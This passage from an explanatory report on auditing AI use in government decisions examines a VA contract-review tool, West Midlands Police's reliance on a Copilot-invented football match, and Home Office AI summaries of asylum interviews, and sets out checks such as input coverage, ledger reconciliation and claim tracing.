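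There is no good basis for matching those 2,210 actions with the 2,000 or so contracts that the tool flagged and concluding that reviewers rejected 80% of its suggestions. Bureaucracy Times' *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026), a detailed account of the report, doesn't mention the AI tool. It also explains that roughly 1,300 of the actions on one VA list were supply contracts that had already ended, so nobody had to spare them.

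The same account describes a very rushed review. On 21 February 2025, officials received 1,049 contract actions to review, clear with senior managers and report on in less than 11 hours. If 20 people had divided the work equally, each would have had under 13 minutes per action. Some offices didn't finish, and VA advisers and DOGE representatives ordered the terminations to go ahead anyway. Around that time, according to an internal email, staff who wanted to keep a contract had to justify it in no more than 255 characters.

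All of this happened before Lavingia arrived, as did the largest announced round of cuts. *VA to terminate 585 non-mission-critical or duplicative contracts* (2025) announced those cancellations on 5 March, nearly two weeks before he wrote the tool. The February deadlines are a reason to doubt that later reviews were thorough, but they don't show how those reviews were done.

The inspector general found that the VA had generally complied with the rules for terminating contracts, as Heckman reports in *VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews* (2026). But those rules let the government end a contract whenever doing so is in its interest, so a termination can comply even if the reason for it came from a bad label. The public evidence still doesn't show how many contracts the VA cancelled because of the tool, or whether anyone read those contracts first.

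### The input coverage test

An assessor can find out what a model received without knowing who approved the result. In the input coverage test, the assessor first compares the length of each source document with the length of the text that reached the model. The assessor needs the original file, the text the software extracted from it, and the prompt as sent. If the extracted text is much shorter than the original, the software failed to read part of the file. If the prompt contains less than the extracted text, some of the text was cut after extraction.

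Fixed limits are often visible in the code, as Lavingia's was. If the code isn't available, the assessor can sort the logged inputs by length. Hundreds of inputs of exactly 10,000 characters would almost certainly mean the software was cutting them short. The assessor should also count the documents supplied for each contract, because the contract's current value may be in a later amendment that never reached the model.

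Next, the assessor places a decisive fact late in a long document. Suppose a maintenance contract runs to 60,000 characters and says nothing about safety. The assessor makes two copies and adds a sentence saying that the equipment is critical to patient safety, at character 2,000 in one copy and at character 50,000 in the other. The assessor then runs the original and both copies through the tool several times each, because a model can give different answers to the same input.

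With Lavingia's cut-off, the model would receive the same text from the copy with the late sentence as from the original, so that sentence couldn't affect the label. If the early sentence changes the label and the late one doesn't, the software is probably cutting the text, although a model can also miss details in a long input. The logged prompt will show whether the text was cut. If neither sentence changes the label, the fault is probably elsewhere, perhaps in the instructions.

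The housing association could run the same test on repair requests. A tenant might begin with the history of three earlier boiler visits and mention a child's asthma only at the end. If the software sends only the first 500 characters to the model, the mention of asthma will be cut off, however good the model is at summarising.

### Checking figures against a ledger

Extracted figures need a separate check, because a model can pick the wrong number even when it receives the whole document. The easiest check is to sort the column of values and count repeats. About 1,100 contracts at exactly $34 million should have stood out within minutes, before anyone opened a contract. Some repeats have an innocent explanation, such as a standard annual fee, so the assessor should open a few matching contracts before drawing a conclusion.

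A fuller check compares each figure with an authoritative ledger that the organisation keeps independently of the tool. For US federal contracts, this is the Federal Procurement Data System, which the GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) calls the authoritative source of procurement data. The assessor matches records by contract number, then compares the value, the date and whether the contract has ended. Lavingia's tool didn't need a model to find contract values, since public databases already held them.

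Lawmakers also checked a list of more than 445 cancelled contracts that the VA sent to Congress in May 2025. *Takano, Blumenthal, King, Colleagues Demand Full Accounting of Cancelled VA Contracts*, from the House Veterans' Affairs Committee Democrats, reported that at least 80 had ended under the previous administration and that the federal ledger didn't show some of the others as cancelled. The listed costs came to $120.8 billion, which would be more than a quarter of the VA's annual budget, according to *VA Shuffles Money from Canceled Contracts* (2025). The inspector general later found that one entry of over $21 billion should have been about $74 million.

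Bureaucracy Times attributes those errors to a dashboard that miscalculated values and to officials who didn't know contracting terms, so AI apparently wasn't involved. Reconciliation catches a wrong figure whatever its source, but it can't by itself show that a model produced it.

The GAO checked DOGE's published savings across the whole government. According to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Peters & Blumenthal Release GAO Report Finding DOGE Misled Americans*, it found no termination action on 2,503 contracts, about 19% of those on DOGE's list. DOGE had claimed $27.4 billion in savings from these contracts.

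Spending records can also contain errors. The GAO has reported significant problems with the data on USAspending.gov, a public site that draws partly on the procurement system. A mismatch between the tool's figure and the record can also be legitimate, because a contract's maximum value, the amount committed so far and the amount still unspent are different figures. The assessor has to establish which figure the tool was supposed to extract before counting a difference as an error.

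## The police report behind a football fan ban

On 6 November 2025, the Birmingham football club Aston Villa hosted the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in the Europa League. Maccabi's supporters couldn't attend because Birmingham's safety advisory group had decided on 16 October to give them no tickets. The group, which includes the council, the police and event organisers, advises on safety at sports grounds. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban. In a later report to the group, the force mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and the London club West Ham United that never took place. The claim came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that can search the web.

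The humanities grants and the veterans' contracts went through an AI step set up to handle hundreds of cases. In Birmingham, a member of staff asked Copilot a question, and the answer passed through an email, a plan and a briefing into a report, where it appeared next to claims from police officers. By then, senior officers didn't know that a model had produced it. An assessor of such a report first has to work out which statements came from AI.

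Andy Cooke, then chief inspector of constabulary, gave the home secretary his preliminary findings in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026). The Home Affairs Committee, the group of MPs that scrutinises the Home Office, followed with *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) in February.

### From a search to a ban

British police run large events with a gold commander, who sets the strategy, a silver commander, who plans how to carry it out, and bronze commanders, who each handle one part. Craig Guildford, then the force's chief constable, dated the Copilot search in a letter to the MPs, Guildford (2026). Combined with the two inquiries, it gives this sequence:

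| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 September | The force's intelligence manager asks Copilot when Maccabi last played in the UK. The silver commander gets the answer by email that day and notes it in the silver plan. |
| 17 September | The intelligence manager includes the match in a briefing to the first gold meeting. |
| 1 October | A chief inspector holds a video call with Dutch commanders about Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. |
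| 7 October | The silver commander briefs the advisory group orally. |
| 9 October | The group's chair asks for a "slightly more clear rationale" for excluding away fans. |
| 10 October | The gold commander replies in a letter that contains several false or exaggerated claims. |
| 16 October | Police brief the group orally again, and it decides to exclude away fans. |
| 24 October | The group meets again to reconsider, with a written police report dated 23 October. The West Ham match appears in it. |

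The advisory group therefore received the claim about the invented match eight days after it had decided on the ban. Public accounts often miss this. In Parallel Parliament's *West Midlands Police Debate* (2026), for example, the MP Caroline Dinenage describes the decision as partly based on the fictitious match. The claim could have influenced the first decision only through the commanders, who had known of it since September. Even then it probably had little influence, because the sentence in the report gave an opponent, a competition and a date, but nothing about how the fans behaved.

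The 10 October letter is more troubling because the group had it before the ban. The MPs found that some of the letter's doubtful claims about Amsterdam came from an AI search. They also saw confidential evidence that a Copilot query had produced some of the force's key claims about the disorder there, but they didn't publish which ones.

It's also unclear how much those claims contributed to the ban. The police already preferred to have no away fans when the chair asked for a better rationale. A review by the UK Football Policing Unit, a national police body, identified what the force had learned about Amsterdam as the "tipping point", and the force had planned to host the visitors until the call of 1 October. Neither inquiry gives a date for the Amsterdam query. If someone ran it before the call, Copilot's answer may have affected how the police understood the Dutch account, but if they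 ran it afterwards, the answer mostly supported a view the police already held.

### What the police wrote and what the Dutch reported

Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the report for the 24 October meeting. Four of them show how much their origins differ.

| Police statement | What inspectors found | Known origin |
|---|---|---|
| Maccabi's most recent UK match was against West Ham on 9 November 2023 | There was no such match | Copilot |
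| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers over several days | Dutch commanders said they had deployed 1,200 | A police estimate, according to Guildford |
| Maccabi fans threw "innocent members of the public into the river" | Someone, apparently from a pro-Palestinian group, threw one Maccabi supporter into a canal | Not public |
| Maccabi fans committed "serious assaults on Muslim taxi drivers" | An official Dutch report mentions a single report of an assault on one driver | Not public |

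Only the West Ham match is known to have been fabricated by AI. The figure of 5,000 police looks just as invented, but Guildford defended it to the MPs as a "professional assumption" about what several days of policing would need. The Dutch commanders instead remembered telling the British officers that 5,000 police had worked at an Israel match in Paris. The force's own record of the call gave about 2,000 for Amsterdam. Whichever account is right, the number came from people rather than AI, and the report presented it as fact.

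The canal claim reverses who did what to whom. A language model could make that mistake when combining several news stories, and so could an officer working from memory. A similar phrase appears in the 10 October letter, which contained some AI material, but that isn't enough to attribute the phrase to Copilot. An assessor who finds a false statement shouldn't assume that AI wrote it, even if AI wrote other parts of the document.

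The disorder in Amsterdam was real, and Cooke says he doesn't want to downplay it. Dutch records describe Maccabi fans damaging property and tearing down Palestinian flags, followed by violent and antisemitic attacks on the fans. The MPs also accepted that the Birmingham match was high-risk. Correcting the errors would have weakened the case for a ban, but it is unclear whether the group would have decided differently.

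### Confirmation bias

Cooke concluded that confirmation bias influenced how the police reached their recommendation and how strongly they made it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and believe information that fits what one already expects. He found no evidence that antisemitism played a part.

The direction of the errors supports his conclusion. Seven of the eight listed inaccuracies make the disorder look worse or the Maccabi fans look more dangerous. The eighth, the West Ham match, does neither. If mistakes were equally likely to go either way, the chance of all seven pointing towards greater danger would be 1 in 128. The real odds are less striking, because Cooke listed only some of the errors and four of the seven come from one passage. Still, careless officers with no expectations would probably have made some mistakes in the fans' favour.

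The way the police gathered information supports the same conclusion. They apparently spoke only to Dutch colleagues, although Maccabi had played in other countries more recently. They had official Dutch reports that contradicted the canal claim. In early September they had received high-confidence intelligence that some people in Birmingham planned to "arm themselves" against the visiting fans. The MPs found that the force still focused heavily on the danger from the Maccabi fans when it presented its case to the group.

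Automation bias, like confirmation bias, would explain why officers accepted a false AI answer. An assessor can distinguish between them by comparing how the same people treated different claims. Automation bias is the better explanation if they readily accepted AI answers but questioned claims from colleagues, and confirmation bias is better if they accepted anything that made the fans look dangerous, whatever its source. Confirmation bias fits West Midlands Police better, since they also repeated exaggerations that had no known connection with AI. But the West Ham match didn't make anyone look dangerous and was still accepted, so a simple lack of checking probably contributed too.

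### Why nobody stopped the false claims

The MPs saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that Guildford didn't know about it at first. An organisation that bans a tool can end up with no procedure for checking the tool's output, because officially nobody is using it.

The police had an early warning about the West Ham match. At the hearing on 6 January 2026, recorded in the Home Affairs Committee's *Football Policing* (2026), Guildford explained that an officer had searched the national football intelligence system for earlier Maccabi matches, found nothing relevant, and then searched on Google. Mark Roberts, the national police lead for football, confirmed that the system had nothing on Maccabi's visits to the UK. He said Maccabi had played there, but police had recorded no incidents. The MP Paul Kohler suggested that this was the answer the police needed. An empty result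 from the authoritative system should have made the police doubt an answer from any other source.

Cooke found that some of the material in the written report had bypassed the force's intelligence structure, and that the bronze commander for intelligence had no part in preparing it. As a result, the force did not properly validate everything it relied on. The bypass does not neatly explain the West Ham error, because the person who used Copilot was the intelligence manager, and sending a claim through the right department helps only if someone there checks it against a source.

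Poor records made the call with the Dutch police almost impossible to verify. Nobody recorded it, but Chief Inspector Mick Wilkinson took notes by hand. He briefed the silver commander that evening and the gold commander the next day. On 9 October, eight days after the call, he turned the notes into an email, and he didn't keep the originals. When the Dutch police later disputed the British account, nobody could establish what they had said or how much had changed in the retelling.

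Under the authority test, the advisory group had more formal power than the NEH's acting chairman had in practice, because it could have refused the recommendation. But the MPs concluded that it hadn't challenged the police enough, even though the events in Amsterdam were on the public record. Cooke thought the force argued so emphatically that members had little choice but to agree. He also mentioned the unusual number and seniority of police officers at the meetings.

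On 9 October the group's chair asked for a clearer rationale, and later asked for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". Each request led to a document with more claims and more errors. Asking the police to justify their recommendation invited them to strengthen the argument. The chair might have learned more by asking for the Dutch reports themselves.

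### The denials and what followed

On 1 December 2025 Guildford told the MPs that the West Ham match came from "social media scraping", and denied that an AI search had produced it. On 6 January he said, "We do not use AI", and attributed the error to a Google search. He gave Cooke's inspectors the same assurance, but another interviewee from the force told them that the match was "an AI hallucination" from Copilot.

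On 12 January, Guildford wrote to correct his evidence and said he had learned of the Copilot search three days earlier. The MPs accepted that he hadn't misled them on purpose. They were less forgiving of his failure to find out sooner, because he had known since 1 December that they were interested in AI, and others in the force knew about Copilot by 6 January.

The Google explanation was partly true. According to Guildford, the force's football officer had searched Google for the same information, separately from the intelligence manager's Copilot search. So if Guildford asked how his staff had looked up Maccabi's last visit, he could have received an honest answer about the Google search instead of the Copilot one.

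Scott Green, who took over as acting chief constable, suspended the use of Copilot, according to Particle.news' *West Midlands Police Halts Copilot and Unveils Operation Strive After Fan‑Ban Failings*. In an August update on its investigation, the Independent Office for Police Conduct announced that a senior officer, a staff member and Guildford may have committed gross misconduct (IOPC, 2026). The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. Two more senior officers are under investigation for possible misconduct. The investigation does not mean that disciplinary proceedings will follow.

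The inspectorate published its final report on 4 September 2026. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) describes its recommendations on AI:

- The College of Policing, which sets professional standards, should update its guidance on managing intelligence to cover AI.
- Chief constables should put robust quality checks around AI-assisted intelligence and risk assessments.
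- New guidance for advisory groups, due by the end of 2026, should tell members to declare any use of AI and to treat AI material as always needing human verification.

These are sensible, but a duty to declare AI use works only if people recognise that they have used it and are willing to say so. "Human verification" could also mean little more than reading a sentence and finding it plausible, as several officers apparently did with the West Ham match.

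More than one police force may have this problem. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) reports that a senior Derbyshire detective is under investigation over alleged use of Copilot in criminal cases.

### The claim-tracing test

Claim tracing is a more demanding form of verification. The assessor works backwards from the finished document, in four steps.

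Assessors can split a document into factual statements and check each one. In one passage, the police wrote that 500 to 600 Maccabi fans had targeted Muslim communities, torn down flags, assaulted taxi drivers and thrown people into the river. Cooke checked these as four separate statements. Someone who checked the passage as a whole might have confirmed that there was disorder in Amsterdam and stopped there.

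To find the origin of each statement, the assessor asks the drafters where it came from and searches emails and earlier drafts for its first appearance. A document that merely repeats the claim isn't the origin. The silver plan and a gold briefing mentioned the West Ham match, but both relied on the same Copilot answer. An AI answer doesn't count as an origin either. If it cites a page, the assessor opens that page; otherwise, the assessor checks a record that should contain the fact, such as West Ham's list of past fixtures.

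Assessors check that the origin exists and supports the statement, since a real source may not support the claim drawn from it. The police told MPs that their Dutch colleagues never wanted Maccabi to play in Amsterdam again. The Dutch confirmed the remark but said the reason was the confrontation between Maccabi fans and locals, not only the fans' behaviour. The housing association's "failed valve" would also fail this check, because the tenant's email reports it only as the engineer's guess, and a summary can easily lose that kind of hedge.

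Assessors need to establish separately when the statement reached each decision-maker. The claim about the West Ham match reached the silver commander on 5 September, but it reached the advisory group in the report for 24 October, so it can't have been among the group's reasons on 16 October. Even investigators can blur this sequence. The IOPC describes the 24 October briefing as having "underpinned" the ban, which can be true only of the decision to keep it.

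The assessor then records each statement as supported, overstated, contradicted or untraceable. An untraceable statement may still be true. Much of what Wilkinson reported from the Dutch call may have been accurate, but nobody can confirm it without his notes. In such a case, the assessor finds that the organisation relied on something it couldn't check.

When a report is too long to trace every statement, an assessor can trace all those the decision depended on, plus a random sample of the rest. If 10% of the rest were faulty, a sample of 30 would contain no faulty statements only about 4% of the time (0.9^30). A sample of 30 with no faulty statements is therefore fairly good evidence that the error rate among the rest is below 10%, though it can't rule out a single serious mistake.

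Claim tracing doesn't find omissions. A report could describe every incident in Amsterdam correctly and still mislead its readers by leaving out the threats against Maccabi fans in Birmingham. As with the tenant's email, the assessor can find that kind of gap only by starting from the source, which here is the intelligence log.

Some signs make a document worth tracing even before anyone has found an error:

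- It gives exact dates or numbers without a source.
- It answers a question on which the organisation's own database has nothing.
- Its claims became more serious after someone asked for a better justification.
- Staff have given different accounts of where a claim came from.

### Finding undeclared AI use

An organisation's official list of AI systems is of limited use here because it depends on what managers know about. West Midlands Police answered a public information request by describing four machine-learning models in use, but someone who opens a chatbot without permission won't add it to such a list.

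The assessor can start from the untraceable statements and look for AI use around the time when each one first appeared.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Logs from the AI tool | Who used a work account and when, and sometimes the question and answer | Personal accounts, and records that the organisation has already deleted |
| Browser and network records | Visits to AI sites from work devices | What the person typed, and anything done on a private phone |
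| Emails and document versions | When a claim first appeared and who added it | Where the person copied it from |
| Separate interviews with drafters | How each person found the information | Searches that people have forgotten or want to hide |

No single row is enough. A log from 5 September can show that an officer used Copilot that day, but not that they relied on its answer. If an email sent an hour later contains the same false match as Copilot's answer, the match almost certainly came from Copilot. Logs and browser records may not be kept for long, so the assessor should ask the organisation, before the interviews begin, to preserve them.

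Guildford was repeating what others had told him, and at least one person below him knew more. Cooke's team conducted 20 interviews, including with the chief constable and several commanders, and the contradiction emerged because they looked beyond the official answer. The people who typed the searches and wrote the first drafts are the best witnesses, and the assessor should interview them separately, before they have agreed on an account.

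"Did you use AI?" is a poor opening question, since many people don't think of a search engine as AI even when it writes an answer above the results. Karen Bradley, who chaired the committee, asked whether the Google search had used Google's AI function, and Guildford could only say he had been told it was a Google search. It works better to ask the drafter to show, on their own computer, how they found a particular fact. The assessor can then see whether they open a chatbot, without having accused anyone.

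Fear of punishment can also keep people quiet. The staff member in Birmingham now faces a gross misconduct investigation, and colleagues elsewhere who have pasted a Copilot answer into a report may be less willing to admit it as a result. Before the interviews, an assessor should find out from management what will happen to people who disclose AI use, and tell interviewees truthfully, even if the answer makes some of them less willing to talk.

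## AI summaries of asylum interviews

People who claim asylum in the UK explain what they fear in a long interview with the Home Office, the interior ministry. A caseworker then decides the claim using the transcript, any other evidence and official information about the claimant's home country. Since April 2026 caseworkers have also had an AI summary of the transcript from a tool called Asylum Case Summarisation. If the summary leaves out a threat or an arrest and the caseworker doesn't notice, the Home Office could send someone back to persecution.

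Unlike DOGE and West Midlands Police, the Home Office tested its tool before putting it into general use, and it published the results in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). An assessor given such an evaluation has to ask which problems its tests could have found.

### The tool and its safeguard

Interview transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. The tool passes the text to a language model, which writes a short summary for the caseworker:

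interview → transcript → AI summary → caseworker's reading → decision

The Home Office's stated safeguard is that caseworkers "cannot use the tool by itself to make a decision". They must also read all the evidence before deciding a claim, according to *Asylum* (2026), a written answer to Parliament by the minister Alex Norris. The first rule means that the software doesn't grant or refuse claims. The second protects applicants only if caseworkers follow it. Even caseworkers who follow it don't have to compare the summary with the transcript, according to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing for Parliament.

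A companion tool, Asylum Policy Search, answers caseworkers' typed questions by finding and summarising the Home Office's notes on conditions in particular countries. All asylum caseworkers have had it since July 2025. The Home Office describes the same safeguard for this tool, and caseworkers are supposed to open the full country note.

### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office piloted each tool in two decision-making units and compared caseworkers who had access to it with colleagues who didn't. It ran two eight-week trials of the summary tool in the same units.

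| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May to June, then September to October | October to December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Logged cases, with and without | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes (32%) | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses used | 26 | 39 |
| Would keep using the tool | 65% | 54% |
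| Follow-up interviews | 11 | 10 |

Technical specialists checked every interview summary before a caseworker could use it. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. The evaluation doesn't give the number of summaries checked, separate invented facts from missing ones, or grade the errors by severity. Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire* reports that campaigners called them "serious errors", but the 9% could include anything from a wrong date to a missing account of torture.

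Only 26 people answered the survey, and six of them (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries. The Home Office left out the second trial's survey because only six people had replied. Later accounts, including the briefing by Alsherif and Deen, refer to 23% of "caseworkers", which sounds like a finding about the whole workforce. The doubts of the six who lacked full confidence are still informative, because they had seen only summaries that specialists had already approved.

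The Home Office reported no comparable specialist check of accuracy for policy search and relied instead on users' opinions. Users who haven't opened the country note can be confident in an answer that is wrong. Of the 39 users who responded, 79% were confident that the answers matched the notes and 5% (two people) were not.

### Did decision quality stay the same?

The Home Office concluded that the summaries had neither improved nor harmed the quality of decisions. Reviewers sampled decisions from both groups and "sustained" a similar proportion in each. This probably means that they found those decisions sound, since they recorded their results in Calibre, the Home Office's system for quality assessments. A legal opinion discussed below instead takes it to mean that the two groups reached similar outcomes.

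The conclusion applies only to summaries that specialists had checked first. Caseworkers never received the faulty 9%, so the pilot couldn't show whether they would have noticed the faults or carried them into decisions. Removing those summaries was right, because real asylum claims were at stake. But the Home Office therefore tested the model together with a specialist check, and the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform without that check.

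The pilot was also too small to detect the likely harm. The evaluation doesn't give the size of the quality sample, but it can't have been larger than the 334 and 95 logged cases if reviewers drew it from them. *A quick one from me on the stats*, a post in an immigration newsletter, gives the Home Office's published decision-quality figure for 2023/24 as 52%, so suppose that about half of decisions normally pass review:

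- difference between the groups that chance alone could easily produce, if reviewers had checked all 429 cases: about 11 percentage points
- fall in quality if all the faulty summaries had reached caseworkers and each had spoiled an otherwise sound decision: 9% × 52% = about 5 points

Even in this extreme case, the harm would have been hard to distinguish from chance, and a smaller sample would have made it harder. "No effect on quality" should therefore be read as "no effect large enough for this pilot to detect".

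When reviewers rejected decisions, none of the reasons they gave related to the tool. But the evaluation doesn't mention reviewers comparing each summary with its transcript, so this is weak evidence that the summaries were accurate. A reviewer might record that a caseworker had overlooked an arrest without knowing that the summary had left it out.

The Home Office was fairly open about these limits, stating that the pilots were small, the units weren't representative and the methods depended on self-reporting. It recommended fixing the tools' known limitations before a full rollout, monitoring them closely at first and evaluating them again afterwards. It also had a comparison group, which none of the organisations in the earlier cases had. The evaluation is a reasonable early study, but it is a problem when people cite it as evidence that the tool is reliable in general use.

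### Where the 23 minutes came from

A saving of 23 minutes, or 32%, implies that caseworkers spent about 72 minutes reviewing a transcript without the tool and about 49 with it. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) argues that the minutes saved would have been spent reading the record, so the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead.

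The 23-minute saving is a good reason for suspicion, but caseworkers could save that much time and still read every page. Those in the pilot described the summary as a refresher. Someone returning to a familiar case may need less time to find their place, and people generally read faster when they know the outline of a story. Skimming the pages that the summary didn't mention could also produce the same average saving.

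The Home Office interviewed only 11 people about the summary tool. None thought that the summary had influenced their decisions, but caseworkers who don't know that a summary left out a fact can't report that the omission affected them.

Assessors can check whether caseworkers rely on the AI summary by listing the facts that each decision letter cites from the interview and counting how many are absent from the summary. Suppose that letters written without the tool cite ten facts on average, three of which a summary would have left out. If letters written with the tool hardly ever cite such facts, caseworkers are probably working from the summary. The check requires only the transcript, the summary and the letter for each case. For cases decided without the tool, assessors can generate a summary afterwards.

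### Summaries without source references

The summaries in the pilot didn't show where in the transcript each statement came from, and some caseworkers said they saved little time as a result. The designers had left references out to keep the pilot technically simple, and the Home Office said it could revisit the choice.

Suppose a summary says that police arrested the applicant's brother in 2021. The applicant may have said so on page 6 of the transcript and corrected the year on page 31. If the summary cited both pages, a caseworker could check them in a minute or two. Otherwise, the caseworker has to search the transcript or take the much quicker option of trusting the summary.

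Missing source references are a sign of weakness, but they don't prove that nobody checks, since a caseworker who has just read the transcript may remember the passage. To test whether checking is practical, the assessor picks ten statements from recent summaries and times caseworkers as they find the supporting passages. If each search takes five minutes and a summary contains 20 statements, a full check would take 100 minutes. That is longer than reading the transcript without a summary, so caseworkers with a daily quota won't do it.

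The assessor should also open a sample of the references to check them, as in claim tracing. References show which pages the summary never cites, though they can't directly reveal an omission. If a summary of a 50-page transcript cites only 12 pages, the assessor can start looking for omissions in the other 38.

A tool could also index the interview transcript instead of summarising it. The Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion by barristers for the UK digital rights organisation, suggests labelling the paragraphs that mention torture, for example. An index can miss a relevant paragraph, as a summary can, but it directs the caseworker to the applicant's own words.

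### What happened after the rollout

Ministers' answers conflict on when the summary tool entered use. On 20 April 2026 Norris wrote that both tools were "currently" in use, but later in the same answer wrote that the summary tool had "not yet been rolled out operationally". Of two answers dated 28 April, one said the tool had become operational the day before and the other said it was not yet operational, perhaps because officials had drafted that answer earlier. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, based on a six-month investigation, also dates the rollout to April. An assessor with access to the system could settle the date by finding the first summary in the live log.

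In April an MP asked how the Home Office would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. During the pilot, specialists read every summary first, but the minister, Norris, mentioned no such check in the reply. Norris pointed to routine quality checks, which assess whether caseworkers considered all the documents, and to a feedback inbox for the policy search tool, with a similar arrangement planned for summaries. Norris gave the same answer, word for word, when asked how the department was monitoring the tools' early use.

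The Home Office later had specialists check 203 live summaries, according to Illingworth, who used its replies to freedom of information requests. At the first stage, 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. At the second stage, 56 summaries that had failed or been flagged were re-examined, and 30 of those failed. If the second verdict is final, the failure rate is 30 out of 203, or 15%.

Both rates are higher than the pilot's 9%, but the standards differ. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. In the live checks, a summary fails if specialists find it unhelpful for getting to know the case or give it a low score for factual consistency. They also score whether it left out the most important facts, but that score can't make it fail, so a readable, accurate summary that never mentions the applicant's arrest could pass. The live figures may therefore understate omissions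 and include some unhelpful summaries that would have been kept in the pilot.

*Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, published by the immigration law information service EIN, reports an estimate that the 203 checks covered about 0.3% of some 70,000 cases between April and July. The Home Office hasn't disclosed how many summaries the tool produced, but the number was probably below 70,000 because the tool started only in late April. Even if the share checked was this small, 203 summaries are enough to estimate the error rate to within about five percentage points, provided specialists chose them at random. The reduction in checking matters much more for applicants, because specialists checked every summary in the pilot and now check very few.

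The feedback inbox received seven reports in four months. Even if caseworkers had received only 20,000 summaries and 10% were faulty, there would have been 2,000 faulty summaries to report. Caseworkers may have noticed errors without reporting them, or they may not have noticed them.

Policy search now gets less scrutiny than summaries. In April, Norris told MPs that specialists were still testing it, though caseworkers had no standard operating procedure for using it. By August, according to EIN, the next minister, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had stopped.

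The time savings are also hard to see in the national figures. EIN cites the campaigners' analysis that monthly initial decisions since April were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision was 29% longer. Staffing or policy changes could explain this, so it doesn't show the tool slowed anyone down. But it does mean that multiplying 23 minutes by the number of claims isn't a reliable way to estimate the total time saved.

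### What applicants are told

Applicants can correct the record of their interview, but they never see the AI summary, and the Home Office doesn't tell them it exists. Norris said that the department doesn't release details of its processes or tools to claimants, and that AI hadn't changed this. The department reasons that the summary is an extra aid and that caseworkers must still read the full transcript.

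Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson disagree in their legal opinion. They conclude that fairness entitles applicants to know about the AI and see what it wrote, and that keeping them uninformed is "likely to be unlawful". They also see a significant risk of unlawful decisions if caseworkers rely on summaries that omit relevant evidence, and they raise concerns under data protection and equality law. A campaign group commissioned the opinion, which is not a court ruling, and much of it is conditional because the barristers had little information about how caseworkers use the tool.

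Much of the dispute depends on whether caseworkers actually read the transcripts. If they all do, a faulty summary is less likely to cause harm, and the Home Office's position is easier to defend. If many don't, some applicants are receiving decisions based on an account of their lives that they had no chance to correct. Applicants could check the summary if they were shown it, since they know what should be in it, but this would take time and translation and might use up some of the 23 minutes saved.

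Outside scrutiny may increase. The borders inspector, who monitors the Home Office's immigration work, asked the campaigners for more information while choosing topics for 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The inspector wouldn't confirm an inspection. The Home Office said it had committed to publishing updated evaluations.

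### Auditing an organisation's own evaluation

An organisation that evaluates its own tool chooses the cases, the measures and the wording of the conclusions. The results may still be right, but the assessor needs the records behind them.

| Question | Records to ask for | Sign of weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Did the organisation test the version it now uses? | Model name, prompt and settings for both versions, with dates | Nobody can say what changed after the test |
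| Did anyone remove errors first? | Every output produced, including rejected ones, with the reasons | The live system has no equivalent check |
| Did evaluators observe reliance or ask about it? | Reading logs, decision letters and interview notes | The only evidence is that staff denied it |
| Did error rates differ between groups? | Errors by language, nationality and length of transcript | The evaluation gives only an overall rate |
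| Could the test have detected serious harm? | Sample sizes and the smallest difference the test could find | "No effect" appears without a sample size |

It is unclear whether the second pilot's results apply to the version of the summary tool that was rolled out. The pilot ended in October 2024, about 18 months before the rollout, and the tool was still in development for much of that time. Some reports describe the model as GPT-4 and others as GPT-4o, and Illingworth notes that no published government document names it. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) adds that suppliers can update a model and that small changes to a prompt can alter the output. The new version might well be better. The Home Office could find out by running the pilot transcripts through it, starting with those whose summaries the specialists rejected. It would also need fresh transcripts,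 in case developers had tuned the tool on the old ones.

An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups. Take 300 summaries with an error rate of 9%:

- 240 interviews in common languages, 5% faulty: 12 summaries
- 60 interviews in less common languages, 25% faulty: 15 summaries
- total: 27 faulty summaries out of 300, or 9%

Applicants in the second group would face five times the risk, and the published figure would be the same. For the summary tool, the Home Office compared the outcomes of claims for the most common nationality and found no significant difference, but acknowledged that the pilot was too small to test every characteristic. It didn't publish error rates by nationality or language. Those would measure something different, because a summary can be wrong even when the claim succeeds. A larger random sample would help, but checking more summaries from the smaller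 groups would give an answer sooner.

An organisation can use closed cases to test what happens when faulty summaries reach caseworkers. Caseworkers who don't know the case receive the transcript and a summary that specialists have rejected, then write a practice decision. The assessor checks whether the summary's errors appear in that decision. The errors can be left in because no applicant is at risk. A housing association could run the same test by giving officers rejected summaries of last winter's repair requests and checking which visits they would have booked.

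Internal reviewers can usually get the relevant records, but outsiders may not be able to. In June 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which rules on freedom of information disputes, decided that the Home Office could withhold requested information about the pilot evaluation. ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) cites exemptions for policy-making and for information given in confidence. Requests for simple counts have been more successful and produced the figures for the 203 live checks and the seven inbox reports.

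## AI-written clinical notes and missing safety information

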